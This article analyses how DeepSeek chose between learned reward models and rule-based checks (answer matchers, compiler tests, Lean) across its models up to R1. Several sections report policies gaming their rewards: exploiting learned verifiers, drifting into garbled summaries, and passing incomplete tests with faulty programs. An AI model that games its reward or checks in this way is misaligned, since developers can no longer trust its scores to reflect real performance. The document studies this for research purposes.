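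For reinforcement learning, DeepSeek took about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH from its SFT data and limited responses to 1,024 tokens. Accuracy rose from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on GSM8K and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH. DeepSeek's general chat model at the time, DeepSeek LLM 67B Chat, had almost ten times as many parameters and scored 84.1 per cent on GSM8K and 32.6 per cent on MATH. All the reinforcement learning questions were in English, but accuracy also rose from 84.6 to 88.8 per cent on CMATH, a set of school problems in Chinese.

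Shao and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem before and after this training. Afterwards, the most common answer was right more often, but the share of problems with at least one right answer did not rise. They concluded that reinforcement learning had mostly made the model choose more reliably among answers it could already produce. They thought this might be because they had reused questions from SFT and sampled responses in a simple way.

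DeepSeekMath also compared training methods on a smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters. GRPO with a process reward model did best, followed by GRPO with an outcome reward model. Both beat an online form of rejection sampling, which repeatedly samples from the current policy and fine-tunes it on the correct responses. Ordinary rejection sampling, which takes all its responses from the original SFT model, did worst.

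GRPO's advantage over rejection sampling may not come from the learned reward, because the methods differ in more than their reward source. Both GRPO runs used a reward model, and both forms of rejection sampling used the answer matcher. But rejection sampling also reinforces every correct response equally and never penalises a wrong one, while GRPO pushes the policy away from responses that score below average, and would do so with a rule too. Shao and colleagues report no GRPO run with the answer matcher as the reward, which they would have needed to isolate the reward model's contribution.

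DeepSeek acted on Math-Shepherd's finding that a reward model can become outdated as the policy improves. Its method, called iterative GRPO, collected new responses from the improved policy, labelled them and continued training the reward model on them, mixing in 10 per cent of older data to preserve what it had learned from earlier cases. DeepSeek then made the current policy the new reference model and resumed reinforcement learning. Accuracy improved significantly over two rounds, with the larger gain in the first.

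An answer matcher needs no such retraining, but in early 2024 Shao and colleagues did not propose switching to one. They wrote that the reward function in reinforcement learning is usually a neural reward model, and they suggested future work to make reward models generalise better, express uncertainty and score individual steps more accurately. They also wanted algorithms that could tolerate unreliable rewards, noting that about 20 per cent of PRM800K's labels are wrong even though trained annotators produced them.

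### DeepSeek-Coder-V2 preferred a reward model to test results

DeepSeek soon used GRPO beyond mathematics. It trained the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, with GRPO, as well as the coding model DeepSeek-Coder-V2, from June. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes two sizes of the coding model, with 16 and 236 billion parameters.

DeepSeek collected about 40,000 mathematics and coding prompts for reinforcement learning. Each coding prompt came with test cases, so a compiler could run the policy's program and return 1 if it passed them all and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek trained a reward model on these results and used it to score the programs, rather than using the compiler's results directly as the reward. For mathematics, it used the known answers to decide which responses the reward model should prefer.

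They objected to the raw result because some prompts had only a few test cases, which did not cover everything that could go wrong. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, and the policy writes a program that starts with 0 as the largest number so far and replaces it whenever it finds a bigger one. The program fails if every number is negative, but if no test includes such a list, it passes every test and earns the full reward.

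A reward model can sometimes do better than the tests that produced its labels, because it learns from all the prompts together. Other prompts in the training set might test negative numbers, and programs with the same mistake would fail there. The reward model could then learn to give low scores to programs that start that way, even where the tests miss the mistake. But it could also give a low score to a correct program for a task in which every number is sure to be positive.

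Zhu and colleagues compared the two rewards on DeepSeek's own English and Chinese test sets of problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. They report that the policy trained with the reward model clearly outperformed the one trained with raw compiler results. They describe the reward model as more robust and better at generalising, and used it in all their later experiments.

This is the most direct comparison of the two reward sources in DeepSeek's 2024 papers, and it favours the learned one, but the evidence is limited. The test sets are internal, and both cover the same style of short, self-contained problem. The argument from missing tests also depends on how good the tests are, so it weakens if a developer writes more of them. The comparison also doesn't show whether a policy trained for much longer would start to exploit the reward model.

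Later evidence suggests that the result depends on the reward model. *CodeScaler* (2026) used GRPO on DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 coding problems, to compare rewards from pass-or-fail tests with those from three reward models. The paper's own reward model beat the tests, but a general-purpose one and an earlier one built for code did not. The paper credits its model's training data, which came from verified coding problems, and its methods for extracting code and shaping the scores.

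### DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 took its reward from Lean

Formal proofs avoid the problem of incomplete tests. An answer matcher can accept a right answer reached by bad reasoning, and a set of tests can miss a bug. Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people write theorems and proofs that a computer can check. It accepts a proof only if each step follows from the last. Lean can't check whether the formal theorem expresses what a mathematician meant, but the policy can't affect that if a trusted source supplies the theorem.

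DeepSeek used the results of Lean's proof checks as rewards in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024), published in August. It trained DeepSeekMath's base model further on formal mathematics, applied SFT with formal proofs, and then used what it called "reinforcement learning from proof assistant feedback", in which the policy wrote a whole proof and Lean checked it. The algorithm was again GRPO, as *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving* (2025) notes. DeepSeek had therefore combined GRPO with a rule-based reward about five months before it released DeepSeek-R1, though only for formal theorem proving.

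The model set new records on two benchmarks, scoring 63.5 per cent on miniF2F (high-school mathematics) and 25.3 per cent on ProofNet (undergraduate mathematics). These figures don't isolate the effect of the reward, because DeepSeek had also improved the SFT data and added a tree search that explores different ways of continuing a proof.

Later researchers have also used Lean to score individual steps, which gives a process reward without Math-Shepherd's guesswork. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) used the SFT version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 as one of its starting models. Lean checked each tactic, a command that advances the proof, and the researchers set rewards of −0.05 for a partly valid tactic and −0.1 for an erroneous one, alongside the verdict on the whole proof. They gave Lean 15 seconds per proof and treated anything slower as a failure,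 so a correct proof that took longer would earn nothing.

### How DeepSeek-V3 divided its rewards

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, had to handle writing, role-play and general questions as well as mathematics and code. DeepSeek used GRPO for all of them, with rewards from either fixed rules or a learned model, depending on the type of question. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calls both the rules and the learned model "reward models".

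Rules scored the policy's answers when a program could check them. For some mathematics problems, the policy had to put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a program could find it and compare it with the known result. For LeetCode problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases.

A trained reward model scored everything else. Some questions had a known answer that could be worded in many ways, and for these the reward model only had to check whether the response matched the reference answer. For example, if the reference answer is that a bridge collapsed because its supports had corroded, the response "rust weakened the pillars" is correct, but a program that compares text would probably reject it. Tasks such as creative writing had no reference answer, so the reward model had to score the response without one.

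DeepSeek preferred rules wherever it could use them because, it wrote, they are "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". It trained the reward model from SFT versions of DeepSeek-V3, using data that included the reasoning that led to each score as well as the score itself. DeepSeek says including the reasoning helps reduce reward hacking in specific tasks.

DeepSeek also had DeepSeek-V3 judge its own responses to open-ended questions, taking a vote over several evaluations. DeepSeek reports that it's impractical to write fixed rules for such broad tasks. The approach follows constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a language model give feedback based on written principles. On RewardBench, which tests how well models recognise the better of two responses, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 87.0 per cent with one judgment and 89.6 with a vote of six. The best version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the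 comparison scored 88.7. DeepSeek reports that the feedback considerably improved DeepSeek-V3's results in subjective evaluations.

On LeetCode-style problems, DeepSeek went from preferring a reward model in June to using compiler feedback in December. It was first concerned that a rule with too few tests would reward faulty programs, and later that the policy would learn to exploit the reward model. These concerns can both be justified, and the balance between them may shift as training gets longer or tests improve, but DeepSeek published no new comparison to show that it had. The V3 report also includes no experiment to support its claim that rules resist manipulation.

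DeepSeek-V3's scores don't show how much the change in rewards helped, either. It reached 90.2 per cent on MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH problems, compared with 74.7 for DeepSeek-V2.5. But DeepSeek-V3 also had a much larger base model, and much of its SFT data on reasoning came from an internal version of DeepSeek-R1. When DeepSeek tested such data on DeepSeek-V2.5, the MATH-500 score rose from 74.6 to 83.2 per cent without any change of reward. SFT and reinforcement learning together took about 5,000 of the 2.788 million processor hours used for the whole training run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek presented the following month, relied far more on rule-based rewards.

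The table lists the models in this sequence whose rewards DeepSeek or its researchers described in detail.

| Date | Model | Algorithm | What scored the responses | Role of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Math-Shepherd | PPO | Process reward model | Labelled steps by checking final answers |
| February 2024 | DeepSeekMath | GRPO | Reward model | Supplied the reward model's labels |
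| June 2024 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | GRPO | Reward model | Supplied labels from tests and known answers |
| August 2024 | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | GRPO | Lean | Gave the reward directly |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | GRPO | Rules where possible, a reward model elsewhere | Gave the reward directly for checkable questions |

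## What exactly did DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rules reward?

During training, two rules rewarded DeepSeek-R1-Zero, one for a correct final answer and the other for putting its reasoning between a pair of tags. DeepSeek trained the model from DeepSeek-V3-Base without supervised fine-tuning and released it alongside DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) credits Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO and introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics.

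### Accuracy plus format

The reward for a response is the sum of two scores with equal weight:

$$R = R_{\mathrm{accuracy}} + R_{\mathrm{format}}$$

The accuracy reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. As with DeepSeek-V3, a program compares the boxed answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs the model's code against test cases. The format reward goes to responses that enclose their reasoning in "think" tags. It depends only on the tags, so the quality of the reasoning inside them doesn't affect it.

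The prompt sets out this format in a short template, which describes an assistant that first reasons and then answers, with each part in its own tags. Guo and colleagues left out advice on how to reason, such as an instruction to check the result, because they wanted to see what the policy would develop without it.

Equal weights make the format important at the start of training. For example, a group of 16 responses might include two that are correct and have the tags, two that are correct without them, six that are wrong with them and six that are wrong without them. If each rule returns 1 or 0, the average reward is 0.75. GRPO subtracts this average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the correct responses with tags an advantage of +1.89, the wrong ones without tags −1.13 and all the others +0.38. Training therefore reinforces a wrong answer with tags as much as a correct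 answer without them. Once every response has the tags, the format reward adds 1 to every total and cancels out when GRPO subtracts the average, so only correctness affects the update.

DeepSeek used no trained reward model for these tasks, citing the risk of reward hacking. It also gave up on process rewards, although two core contributors to R1, Peiyi Wang and Zhihong Shao, had worked on the process reward model Math-Shepherd. In the supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek explains that it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to decide whether a step is correct.

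### A mathematics problem and a coding problem

The supplement reproduces a competition problem of the kind an answer matcher can mark. For a positive integer $n$, let $S_n$ be the smallest possible value of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sqrt{(2k-1)^2 + a_k^2}$$

where $a_1$ to $a_n$ are positive numbers that add up to 17. Only one $n$ makes $S_n$ a whole number, and the task is to find it. The minimum turns out to be $\sqrt{n^4 + 289}$. If this equals a whole number $m$, then $(m - n^2)(m + n^2) = 289$. The only factors that work are 1 and 289, which gives $n^2 = 144$ and $n = 12$.

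A response that reasons inside the tags and ends with the correct answer, 12, in a box scores 1 for accuracy and 1 for format. A response that gets the rest of the algebra right but forgets the last square root and puts 144 in the box scores 0 for accuracy. One that tries $n = 1, 2, 3$ and so on until it reaches a whole number scores full marks, and so does a lucky guess.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, warns against treating the written reasoning as a record of how the model solved the problem. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, he points out that every token in a successful response receives the reward, including tangents and dead ends. Over thousands of updates, training should still favor useful steps over useless ones, because useful steps appear more often in correct responses.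 But it can also reinforce habits that merely accompany success.

The answer matcher also has to accept different ways of writing the same result. If the reference answer is $x^2 + 3x - 2$, a plain text comparison would reject $3x - 2 + x^2$. DeepSeek used SymPy, a Python algebra library, to parse and compare expressions when it checked answers for R1's first SFT data.

For coding, the supplement gives an example from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming contest problems. A program receives a stack of cards and a number $K$, moves $K$ cards from the bottom to the top without changing their order, and prints the new stack. With cards 1 2 3 4 5 and $K = 3$, the correct output is 3 4 5 1 2. A program that mistakenly moves cards from the top to the bottom prints 4 5 1 2 3 and fails. The problem's other example has the cards 1 2 1 2 1 2 and $K = 2$, for which both programs print 1 2 1 2 1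 2. A training rule with only that test would give the faulty program the full accuracy reward.

### The questions DeepSeek selected

Designing the reward included choosing questions that a program could grade. The supplement lists about 80,000 prompts for reinforcement learning on reasoning, all in Chinese or English.

| Subject | Prompts | What the policy produces | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
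| Mathematics | 26,000 | A number, expression or equation | Match with the reference answer |
| Code | 17,000 | A program or a bug fix | Hidden test cases or unit tests |
| Science (STEM) | 22,000 | One of four to eight options | Match with the correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | An option or a number | Match with the correct answer |

The mathematics questions range from exam questions to international olympiad problems. The text also mentions 8,000 bug-fixing problems that DeepSeek took from real issues on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each comes with a description of the fault, the faulty code and unit tests that the code fails. The table appears to count these problems among the 17,000 coding prompts, while the text describes them as additional.

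Nearly half the science questions are about chemistry, and most of the rest are about biology or physics. They are all multiple-choice, which makes them easy to mark but easy to guess. A policy that picks at random from four options will be right about four times in a group of 16. Each of those four responses gets an advantage of +1.73 from the accuracy reward, whatever its reasoning. Lucky guesses should average out over many questions, but they add noise that questions with numerical answers mostly avoid.

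The logic set includes brain teasers from the web as well as ciphers, number games and other puzzles that DeepSeek generated automatically. It also contains coding problems that DeepSeek converted into reasoning questions using their known inputs and outputs.

In mathematics, R1-Zero's rules rewarded correct final answers. DeepSeek left out proofs because their correctness is difficult to determine. It had used Lean to check the formal proofs of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, but Lean cannot check a proof in ordinary language, and such a proof has no final answer to match.

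### How DeepSeek built test cases

Math competition problems usually come with an answer, but programming contests often keep their tests secret. DeepSeek collected problems from the contest sites Codeforces (5,151) and AtCoder (2,504) for R1's "cold-start" data, a small set of examples for SFT before reinforcement learning. The original tests weren't public, so DeepSeek built its own.

DeepSeek prompted an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, to write Python programs that generate test inputs. The supplement's example is a problem about counting certain substrings (stretches of consecutive letters) in a word. The generators produce batches of random words, some 10,000 letters long, and long words that repeat a single letter. These extreme inputs catch programs that give the right answer but take too long.

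The team then used submissions known to be correct to remove invalid tests, and from the rest selected sets of tests that exposed mistakes in submissions known to be incorrect. In the card problem, this selection would favour the test with cards 1 to 5 over the one with alternating cards, because only the first distinguishes the correct program from the reversed one.

This partly answers DeepSeek's reason for preferring a reward model for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which was that a few tests miss too many errors. But the filter still depends on the incorrect submissions DeepSeek had collected, and the policy might make a mistake that none of them contains. The supplement describes this procedure only for the cold-start data. It calls the hidden tests for reinforcement learning comprehensive, but doesn't explain where they came from.

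Rule-based rewards therefore still depend on human work. People wrote the exam questions, their answers and the contest submissions, and a language model wrote the test generators. DeepSeek needed this material beforehand, but it didn't need anyone to score the policy's millions of responses.

Running the checks also takes time, so DeepSeek's training system runs them in parallel with other work to keep the processors busy. This wasn't enough for software engineering tasks, where Guo and colleagues say slow evaluations kept them from applying large-scale reinforcement learning.

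### The training run and its results

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. At each step, the model generated 16 responses to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million responses. DeepSeek capped each response at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and then doubled the limit, after which both accuracy and response length jumped.

Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 of Nvidia's H800 processors, which would cost $202,000 at a rental price of $2 per processor-hour. The better-known figure of $294,000 also includes training R1 and creating its supervised fine-tuning data. Neither figure includes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on other processors or the base model, which cost roughly $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025).

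On AIME 2024, an American competition for high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose during training from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, or from about 5 of the 30 problems to 23. Human competitors average 37.8 per cent. Taking the most common of many sampled answers raised R1-Zero's score to 86.7 per cent. In the MATH collection, accuracy on the easier problems soon reached 90 to 95 per cent and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest of the five levels rose from about 55 to 90 per cent.

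DeepSeek-V3 started from the same base model as R1-Zero but went through SFT and training on general requests, so comparing the two gives some idea of what R1-Zero learned from the rules and what the rules didn't cover.

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2% | 77.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science | 59.1% | 75.8% |
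| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | 36.2% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 42.0% | 43.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing | 49.6% | 12.2% |
| IFEval | Following format instructions | 86.1% | 46.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Open-ended requests | 70.0% | 24.7% |

R1-Zero did much better than DeepSeek-V3 on the kinds of problems its rules had graded, but much worse at following instructions and answering open-ended requests. Rewarding one format for thousands of steps evidently didn't teach it to follow others. The comparison probably understates the gains in reasoning, because DeepSeek-V3's SFT data included reasoning from an internal version of R1.

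Some of these gains could come from memorization rather than reasoning, since the base model's training data run to July 2024, after AIME 2024 took place. DeepSeek removed texts that shared a sequence of ten words or symbols with a test question or its solution, but acknowledges that this doesn't catch paraphrases. A better test is CNMO 2024, a Chinese competition held after July 2024, where R1-Zero scored 88.1 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 scored 43.2 per cent.

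Some people also suspected that R1 had learned from the outputs of OpenAI's reasoning models. DeepSeek denied this to the *Nature* referees, as Scientific American reported, but acknowledged that the base model's web data would include some AI-generated text. The supplement describes an experiment that avoids most of this problem. DeepSeek applied similar reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024 and 18.1 per cent on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9 and 4.6 per cent for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. This is good evidence that rule-based rewards can improve reasoning without examples from OpenAI, though the scores are far below R1-Zero's.

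The starting model matters because, as Kambhampati told Science News, the accuracy reward gives no learning signal when every attempt at a question is wrong. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME, and their longer responses became repetitive. DeepSeek succeeded with models of 32 billion parameters and more. But Qwen2-Math-7B also improved, which suggests that earlier training in mathematics can partly make up for small size.

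To look for signs of reflection in R1-Zero's reasoning, DeepSeek counted ten words chosen by three people, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". Neither rule rewarded these words directly, but their count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. Part of the increase may simply come from responses getting longer, especially after DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200.

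### Mixed languages and the consistency reward

R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read, and it mixed English and Chinese within a single response. DeepSeek suspects the mixing came from the base model's training data, which is mostly in those two languages. The accuracy and format rules did not discourage it, because a correct answer earned the same reward whatever mix of languages the response used.

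For R1, DeepSeek first addressed readability with the cold-start data. It took correct solutions from R1-Zero, had people rewrite some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style, and gave these to a language model as examples for rewriting more. People then checked the results. SFT on these data raised the IFEval score from 46.6 to 71.7 per cent, but AIME accuracy fell from 77.9 to 59.0 per cent. Guo and colleagues attribute the loss to the small size of the dataset. Another stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning raised AIME accuracy to 74.0 per cent.

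During that stage DeepSeek added a third rule, the language-consistency reward:

$$R_{\mathrm{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

If 900 of 1,000 words are in the right language, the reward is 0.9. The lost 0.1 is small next to the 1 point for a correct answer, but GRPO can turn it into a strong push towards one language. When all 16 responses in a group are correct and properly formatted, and half score 1.0 for language and half 0.9, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1 and −1.

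DeepSeek tested this rule on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. The model mixed languages more and more during training without the rule, but its language stayed stable when the rule was added. Accuracy on AIME was about the same with the rule, and LiveCodeBench results were slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted the worse results because people prefer readable reasoning. The test covers only one small model, so the drop in performance might differ for R1 itself. It does show that a fixed rule can reward what people prefer, not only correctness, if a program can measure it.

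### What DeepSeek disclosed about its data

DeepSeek released the weights of R1-Zero and R1, code for running them and a sample of the training data, but not the full set. A researcher in AI governance criticised this in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence* and, for a wider audience, in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*. The researcher objects that the main paper says little more about its data than that they came from the internet. The supplement gives the number of problems but doesn't explain where they came from, how DeepSeek collected them, what biases they contain or whether copyright covers them.

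The supplement answers part of this: it names Codeforces, AtCoder and GitHub as sources and dates the mathematics prompts to competitions before 2023. It doesn't discuss copyright or say which exams and websites supplied most of the questions. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, finds a similar gap for the base model. DeepSeek says it used web pages and e-books, but not which of these it collected itself and which came from existing public datasets.

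The number of questions is also uncertain. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, for a total of 332,800 questions, counting repeats. Guo and colleagues describe this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 distinct questions, more than twice the 80,000 reasoning prompts in the supplement's table. DeepSeek may have used a larger set for R1-Zero than the one it later described, but neither document explains the difference.

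## How strong is the evidence that learned reward models were being hacked?

DeepSeek gave reward hacking as its first reason for not using trained reward models in R1-Zero. The only evidence it published is one graph, for a general helpfulness reward model that was not used to train R1-Zero. Other researchers have shown more convincingly that policies exploit learned reward models, even in mathematics. But some learned reward models have remained reliable during training and outperformed rule-based rewards.

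### DeepSeek's stated reasons

In the first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, DeepSeek wrote that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining the reward model takes extra computing power and complicates the training pipeline. The revised version is firmer, and attributes its decision not to use one to DeepSeek's own "observation" that such models are susceptible to hacking. Neither version gives measurements for a reward model that scored reasoning tasks.

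The two reasons are connected, because a reward model needs retraining when the policy outgrows it, as with DeepSeekMath, or learns to exploit it.

DeepSeek also claims that a reward from a model becomes easier to exploit as training progresses. A hypothetical example shows why the length of training matters. Suppose 30 per cent of a policy's ordinary answers earn the reward, and one response in a thousand contains a trick that the scorer always accepts, although the answer is wrong. Each round of training keeps only the rewarded responses and teaches the policy to produce more like them. The trick then becomes 3.3 times as common relative to ordinary answers in every round. After six rounds it appears in 58 per cent of responses, if ordinary answers get no better. A test of the scorer's accuracy before training would hardly have revealed the problem, because the trick then caused only one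 mistake in a thousand responses.

GRPO's updates are smaller than this, but they push in the same direction. The calculation also applies to a rule-based reward with a loophole. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) describes both hand-designed reward functions and reward models used alone as vulnerable to hacking.

### Process rewards and tree search

Early in R1's development, DeepSeek also tried a process reward model, which it lists among its failures in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. DeepSeek notes that steps are hard to define and judge, that labels from a model may be unsatisfactory, and that labels from people are too slow to produce in large numbers.

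One of R1-Zero's own responses illustrates the difficulty. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$ when $a > 1$. The policy squared both sides twice and arrived at

$$x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + (a^2 - a) = 0$$

The model then wrote "Wait", noted an "aha moment" and went back to the original equation. Its algebra up to that point was correct, and the fourth-degree equation it had reached factors into $(x^2 + x + 1 - a)(x^2 - x - a) = 0$, though it looks like a dead end. The answer comes from the first factor. A process reward model would have to score whether the second squaring was a good step and whether going back was useful or a waste of tokens.

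DeepSeek also objects that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking". It cites a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, which supports the general worry about learned reward models. But that study tested ordinary reward models, which score a whole response, and not process reward models. DeepSeek reports no example of its own process reward model being hacked.

DeepSeek still considers process reward models good at ranking a set of finished responses or guiding a search. Those uses don't train the policy on the scores, so it can't learn to exploit them. During large-scale reinforcement learning, DeepSeek found the benefits small compared with the extra computation, though it gives no figures.

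This conclusion differs from that of *DeepSeekMath*, where GRPO with a process reward model did best among the methods compared. But that comparison used a very small model, and R1-Zero's limit on response length was at least 32 times that of DeepSeekMath's main run, which leaves many more steps to define and judge. DeepSeek cautions that its failures don't prove the approach can't work.

DeepSeek had no more success with Monte Carlo tree search, a method it borrowed from the Go program AlphaGo. The policy wrote an answer in parts, and a value model guided the search through possible continuations. DeepSeek then trained both models on the answers the search found, and repeated the process. Because text allows vastly more continuations than Go allows moves, DeepSeek capped how far the search could extend each partial answer, but then the search could get stuck on mediocre ones. It was also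 hard to train a value model well enough to guide the search. DeepSeek doesn't mention hacking here, and a learned scorer can fail because it is inaccurate, without any policy learning to exploit it.

### What DeepSeek's graph shows

The graph in the supplement covers about 700 steps of training with the helpful reward model, which scores how useful a response is. The reward rises while the policy's accuracy on Codeforces problems falls. The reward axis runs from 3 to 5. The accuracy axis runs from 28 to 36 per cent, so accuracy falls by at most about eight percentage points.

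The graph may show reward hacking, as DeepSeek says, but it compares a helpfulness score with performance on a programming test. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model only on questions that don't involve reasoning, so there is no particular reason to expect it to judge code well.

A policy could produce the same curves without exploiting the reward model. Training might make it better at explaining recipes and drafting letters while it loses some programming skill, because the reward doesn't depend on that skill. The reward would rise and Codeforces accuracy would fall, but people might find its answers to everyday questions more helpful than before. Distinguishing this from hacking requires an independent measure of helpfulness, such as human ratings, and the graph has none. DeepSeek also doesn't show any of the responses that earned inflated scores.

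DeepSeek also doesn't identify the model it trained for the graph or say whether the training mix included programming problems with rule-based rewards. It shows only one run, with no run under a different reward for comparison.

R1's final stage of reinforcement learning makes the evidence for hacking less clear. The stage lasted 1,700 steps and used rule-based rewards for reasoning problems. DeepSeek added preference rewards only in the last 400 steps because it was worried about hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029 over the whole stage. So a policy can train on a helpfulness reward for part of a stage and still finish better at programming, at least when rules continue to reward correct programs. DeepSeek doesn't report the rating at step 1,300, so the last 400 steps may have reversed some of the earlier gain.

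The most relevant experiment for R1-Zero would be to train two copies of the same base model with GRPO on the same mathematics questions, using the answer matcher as the reward for one and a reward model trained to predict whether the matcher would accept an answer for the other. The matcher could still check every answer from the second copy without influencing its training. If the reward model's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers stalled or fell, that would be direct evidence of hacking. DeepSeek's training software supports both kinds of reward, but DeepSeek has published no such result for R1-Zero.

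The first version of the R1 paper had no section on reward hacking, and the graph appears in the version that *Nature* published after peer review. *Scientific American* reports that DeepSeek added technical details in response to the referees, including the kinds of data it had used.

### Controlled studies of over-optimisation

Researchers had seen policies exploit learned reward models well before R1, sometimes with results that any reader would recognise as bad. OpenAI used a reward model to train policies to summarise online posts, and let them drift different distances from the original model. In one post, a 28-year-old wondered whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. A policy that had drifted slightly summarised this in a clear sentence, but one that had drifted very far wrote about a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby, followed by strings of question marks.

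Gao and colleagues studied the effect systematically in 2022. Human ratings throughout training would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, then optimised policies against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. This comes closer to demonstrating hacking than DeepSeek's graph does, because both scores were supposed to measure the same quality. However, the large model was only a substitute for human judges, and the tasks were general requests, not mathematics.

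*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a controlled comparison of three scorers for training a model on mathematics. The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B for 700 steps on the Skywork-OR1 problem set with each scorer. One was a rule-based answer checker. The other two combined that checker with a language model that judges whether an answer is correct, either R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B or general-verifier. OpenAI's GPT-4o also assessed the answers as an independent check.

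By step 400, the training reward from R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B was far from the reward that GPT-4o's assessments would have given. The policy had learned to earn reward from this verifier without solving the problems, and it ended up performing much worse than the policies from the other two runs. The researchers treat this as confirming what they had seen on another set of mathematics problems.

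But the run with general-verifier finished ahead of the run with the rule alone. The researchers attribute this mainly to the verifier's higher recall, meaning it recognised more of the correct answers. A rule that rejects a correct answer because of its wording discourages the good reasoning that led to it. A model that recognises such answers without accepting many wrong ones gives the policy a better training signal.

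This is much better evidence than DeepSeek's graph that a learned scorer can be hacked on mathematics, since the reward and the check both concern whether the answer is right. It is limited as evidence about R1-Zero, which has 671 billion parameters, because the policy had 7 billion and the exploited verifier only 1.5 billion. A verifier of this kind also has an easier job than a preference reward model, because it judges correctness instead of overall quality. In one respect this makes the failure more worrying, since the policy exploited a scorer even though its task was narrow and well defined.

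The result also conflicts with a claim in DeepSeek's supplement. DeepSeek says it found both rules and a language model that compares an answer with a known correct one to be robust against reward hacking. It recommends the language model for answers of a phrase or a sentence, and warns that this method doesn't extend well to long or open-ended writing. DeepSeek may have used a much stronger judge than a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which would explain the difference, but it gives no measurements. Its position is still less absolute than its sentence about neural reward models suggests, because it accepts a trained model as a scorer if the model has a correct answer to compare against.

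Comparisons on code are mixed too. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's reward model beat raw compiler results, but in *CodeScaler* only one of three reward models beat pass-or-fail tests. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward only has to be reliable enough that optimising it improves performance on the real task. Some learned scorers meet that standard over hundreds of training steps, but there is much less public evidence about whether any would meet it over R1-Zero's 10,400.

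### Cost, simplicity and checkable answers

DeepSeek might have chosen rules even if hacking had never been a problem. If a program can already check an answer, a reward model trained to predict the program's result is an extra component that needs training data, memory and a pass through a large network for every response. DeepSeek's reward model for helpfulness, for example, had the same architecture as R1, with an added layer that outputs a score.

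Training a learned reward model once takes fairly little compute compared with training R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained the helpful reward model in a single pass on 66,000 pairs, or 132,000 responses, while R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million responses, roughly 40 times as many. Keeping a reward model up to date would take more compute. DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference model every 400 steps, and retraining a reward model on 132,000 responses at the same intervals would have meant processing more than 3 million responses over the run. Each retraining would also have changed the meaning of the reward, so the team would have had to check the new model before continuing. This supports DeepSeek's complaint about resources and complexity, but how strongly depends on how often the reward model would have needed retraining.

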